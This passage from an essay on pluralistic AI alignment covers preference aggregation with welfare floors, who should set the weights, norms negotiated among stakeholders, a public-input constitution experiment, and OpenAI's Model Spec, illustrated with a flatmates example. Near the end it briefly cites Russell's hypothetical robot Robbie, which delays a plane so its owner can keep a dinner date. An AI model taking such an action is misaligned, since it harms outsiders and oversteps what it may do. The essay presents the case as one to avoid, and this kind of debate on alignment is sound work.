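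The paper tests the method on several sets of real choices, including judgements of chatbot answers by 2,387 annotators. Maximising the sum, ordinary RLHF and drawing an annotator at random all left some people worse off than if the model had picked between answers by chance. A suitable floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people, which may be right, but we can't establish that from the calculation.

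The results depend on describing chatbot answers by only 15 features. If the features leave out something that matters to a minority, the floor won't protect that minority from losing it. The paper also notes that whoever sets the weights and floors has a great deal of power, but it does not settle who that should be.

### Who may choose the rule

Ana can set the weights on her own wants, but a developer who sets the weights on Jo, Kim and Lee is deciding whose losses count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is therefore mainly a problem of governance. LaCroix suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it, rather than just whether it is aligned. A system can transparently pursue exactly the goal its developers gave it and still serve one group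 while making another worse off. For example, the communities most affected by software that predicts where crimes will occur have the least opportunity to correct it.

Some philosophers look for principles that everyone could accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Iason Gabriel, who assumes that people will go on disagreeing about morality. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't prove it to everyone else, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people with different moral views can endorse for their own reasons. One person might support a right not to be tortured because they believe human life is sacred, and another because such rights prevent suffering.

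If people don't already agree, we can ask what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance that also hid their moral beliefs. They would probably want AI to be safe and subject to human control, and they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. This gives the losers a better justification than telling them they were outvoted. However, people may agree on a word without agreeing on what it requires. Jo, Kim and Lee could all insist that the machine be fair, but one might take fairness to mean the highest total and another the best result for the worst off. They would then be back to choosing between B and C.

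Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and reject combined preferences as the goal. They point out that annotators usually judge whether an output meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. The best way to combine their answers therefore depends on the question. Counting users' answers is a reasonable way to measure whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but not to decide whether it should write them, because copyright holders also have a claim and might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice that an output demeans some group, it may be better to ask people in that group, who are likely to know more about the harm.

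Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the norms it follows. Different systems would have different norms. For example, a driverless car would have to follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would have to avoid harmful language. A machine would need to learn only a limited set of constraints instead of everybody's preferences about everything. The proposal also doesn't require any developer to be impartially benevolent, which the researchers think is too much to expect of companies that have to raise money and obey their governments.

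One objection is that people may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine could follow norms that people would have agreed on if they had negotiated. Where an AI system hardly affects outsiders, each group can use its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system does serious harm to others, but even then Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on minimum standards than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

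This seems right about minimum standards. All three flatmates might agree that the machine mustn't lie to the landlord or sign a lease without asking them. They would find it harder to agree on a norm that decides between B and C. A rule that nobody should score below 2 favours Lee, although it sounds impartial, and Jo and Kim would see this from the table. A machine that follows the norm they would have agreed on has to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place, and Lee might not accept the prediction.

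Russell could reply, as he did to Gardels, that trade-offs between people remain whoever makes the decision. A committee that negotiates norms still has to decide how much risk driverless cars may impose on pedestrians to save passengers time, and refusing to calculate a sum doesn't remove that risk. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks negotiation removes the conflict, but it doesn't show that the procedure is unimportant. People who lose under a rule they helped choose, and can later try to change, have had a say that a calculation on their behalf wouldn't have given them.

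### Asking the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. Compared with a model trained on the company's own principles, the new model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and did about as well at language and mathematics.

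The organisers, rather than the participants, also chose the rule for combining the votes. The votes revealed two main groups of opinion, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both. They scored each statement by multiplying its levels of support in the two groups, so a statement that 60% of each group accepted would score 0.36, while one that 90% of one group and 20% of the other accepted would score only 0.18. This is a sensible choice that protects a minority from being outvoted, for much the same reason that Nash's product protects a bargainer who would gain little from a deal.

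Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the exercise as evidence that developers can align assistants with norms that people choose collectively, but note that such methods so far apply only to one kind of AI system. The more recent data cover more people, but the 2,387 annotators were asked to compare answers, not to propose principles. Researchers can use those comparisons to calculate who would gain or lose under each rule, but they would have to ask a further question to find out which rule the annotators would accept.

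### Serving a user within limits

When developers write rules for their assistants, they don't generally start by adding up what everyone wants. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An assistant should help people with what they value, usually treating their instructions as the best evidence of this, but must stay within firm boundaries set by OpenAI.

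This is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' picture of a good assistant, which promotes its user's interests without disregarding other people, than to Russell's machine that maximises everyone's total utility. If Ana asks for help renting flat C, the assistant can help her write a strong application without first working out whether another applicant would enjoy the flat more. It should refuse to help her send the landlord false complaints about a rival. It should also refuse to delay a plane so that its user can keep a dinner date, as Russell's robot Robbie did for its owner.

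Rules of this kind work best when there is one user and the main danger is to outsiders. If Jo, Kim and Lee share an assistant, being faithful to their intentions doesn't by itself settle whose should prevail when they conflict. Even with Ana's assistant, annotators she has never met helped determine what counts as a helpful answer, and OpenAI decided how much harm to others is too much.
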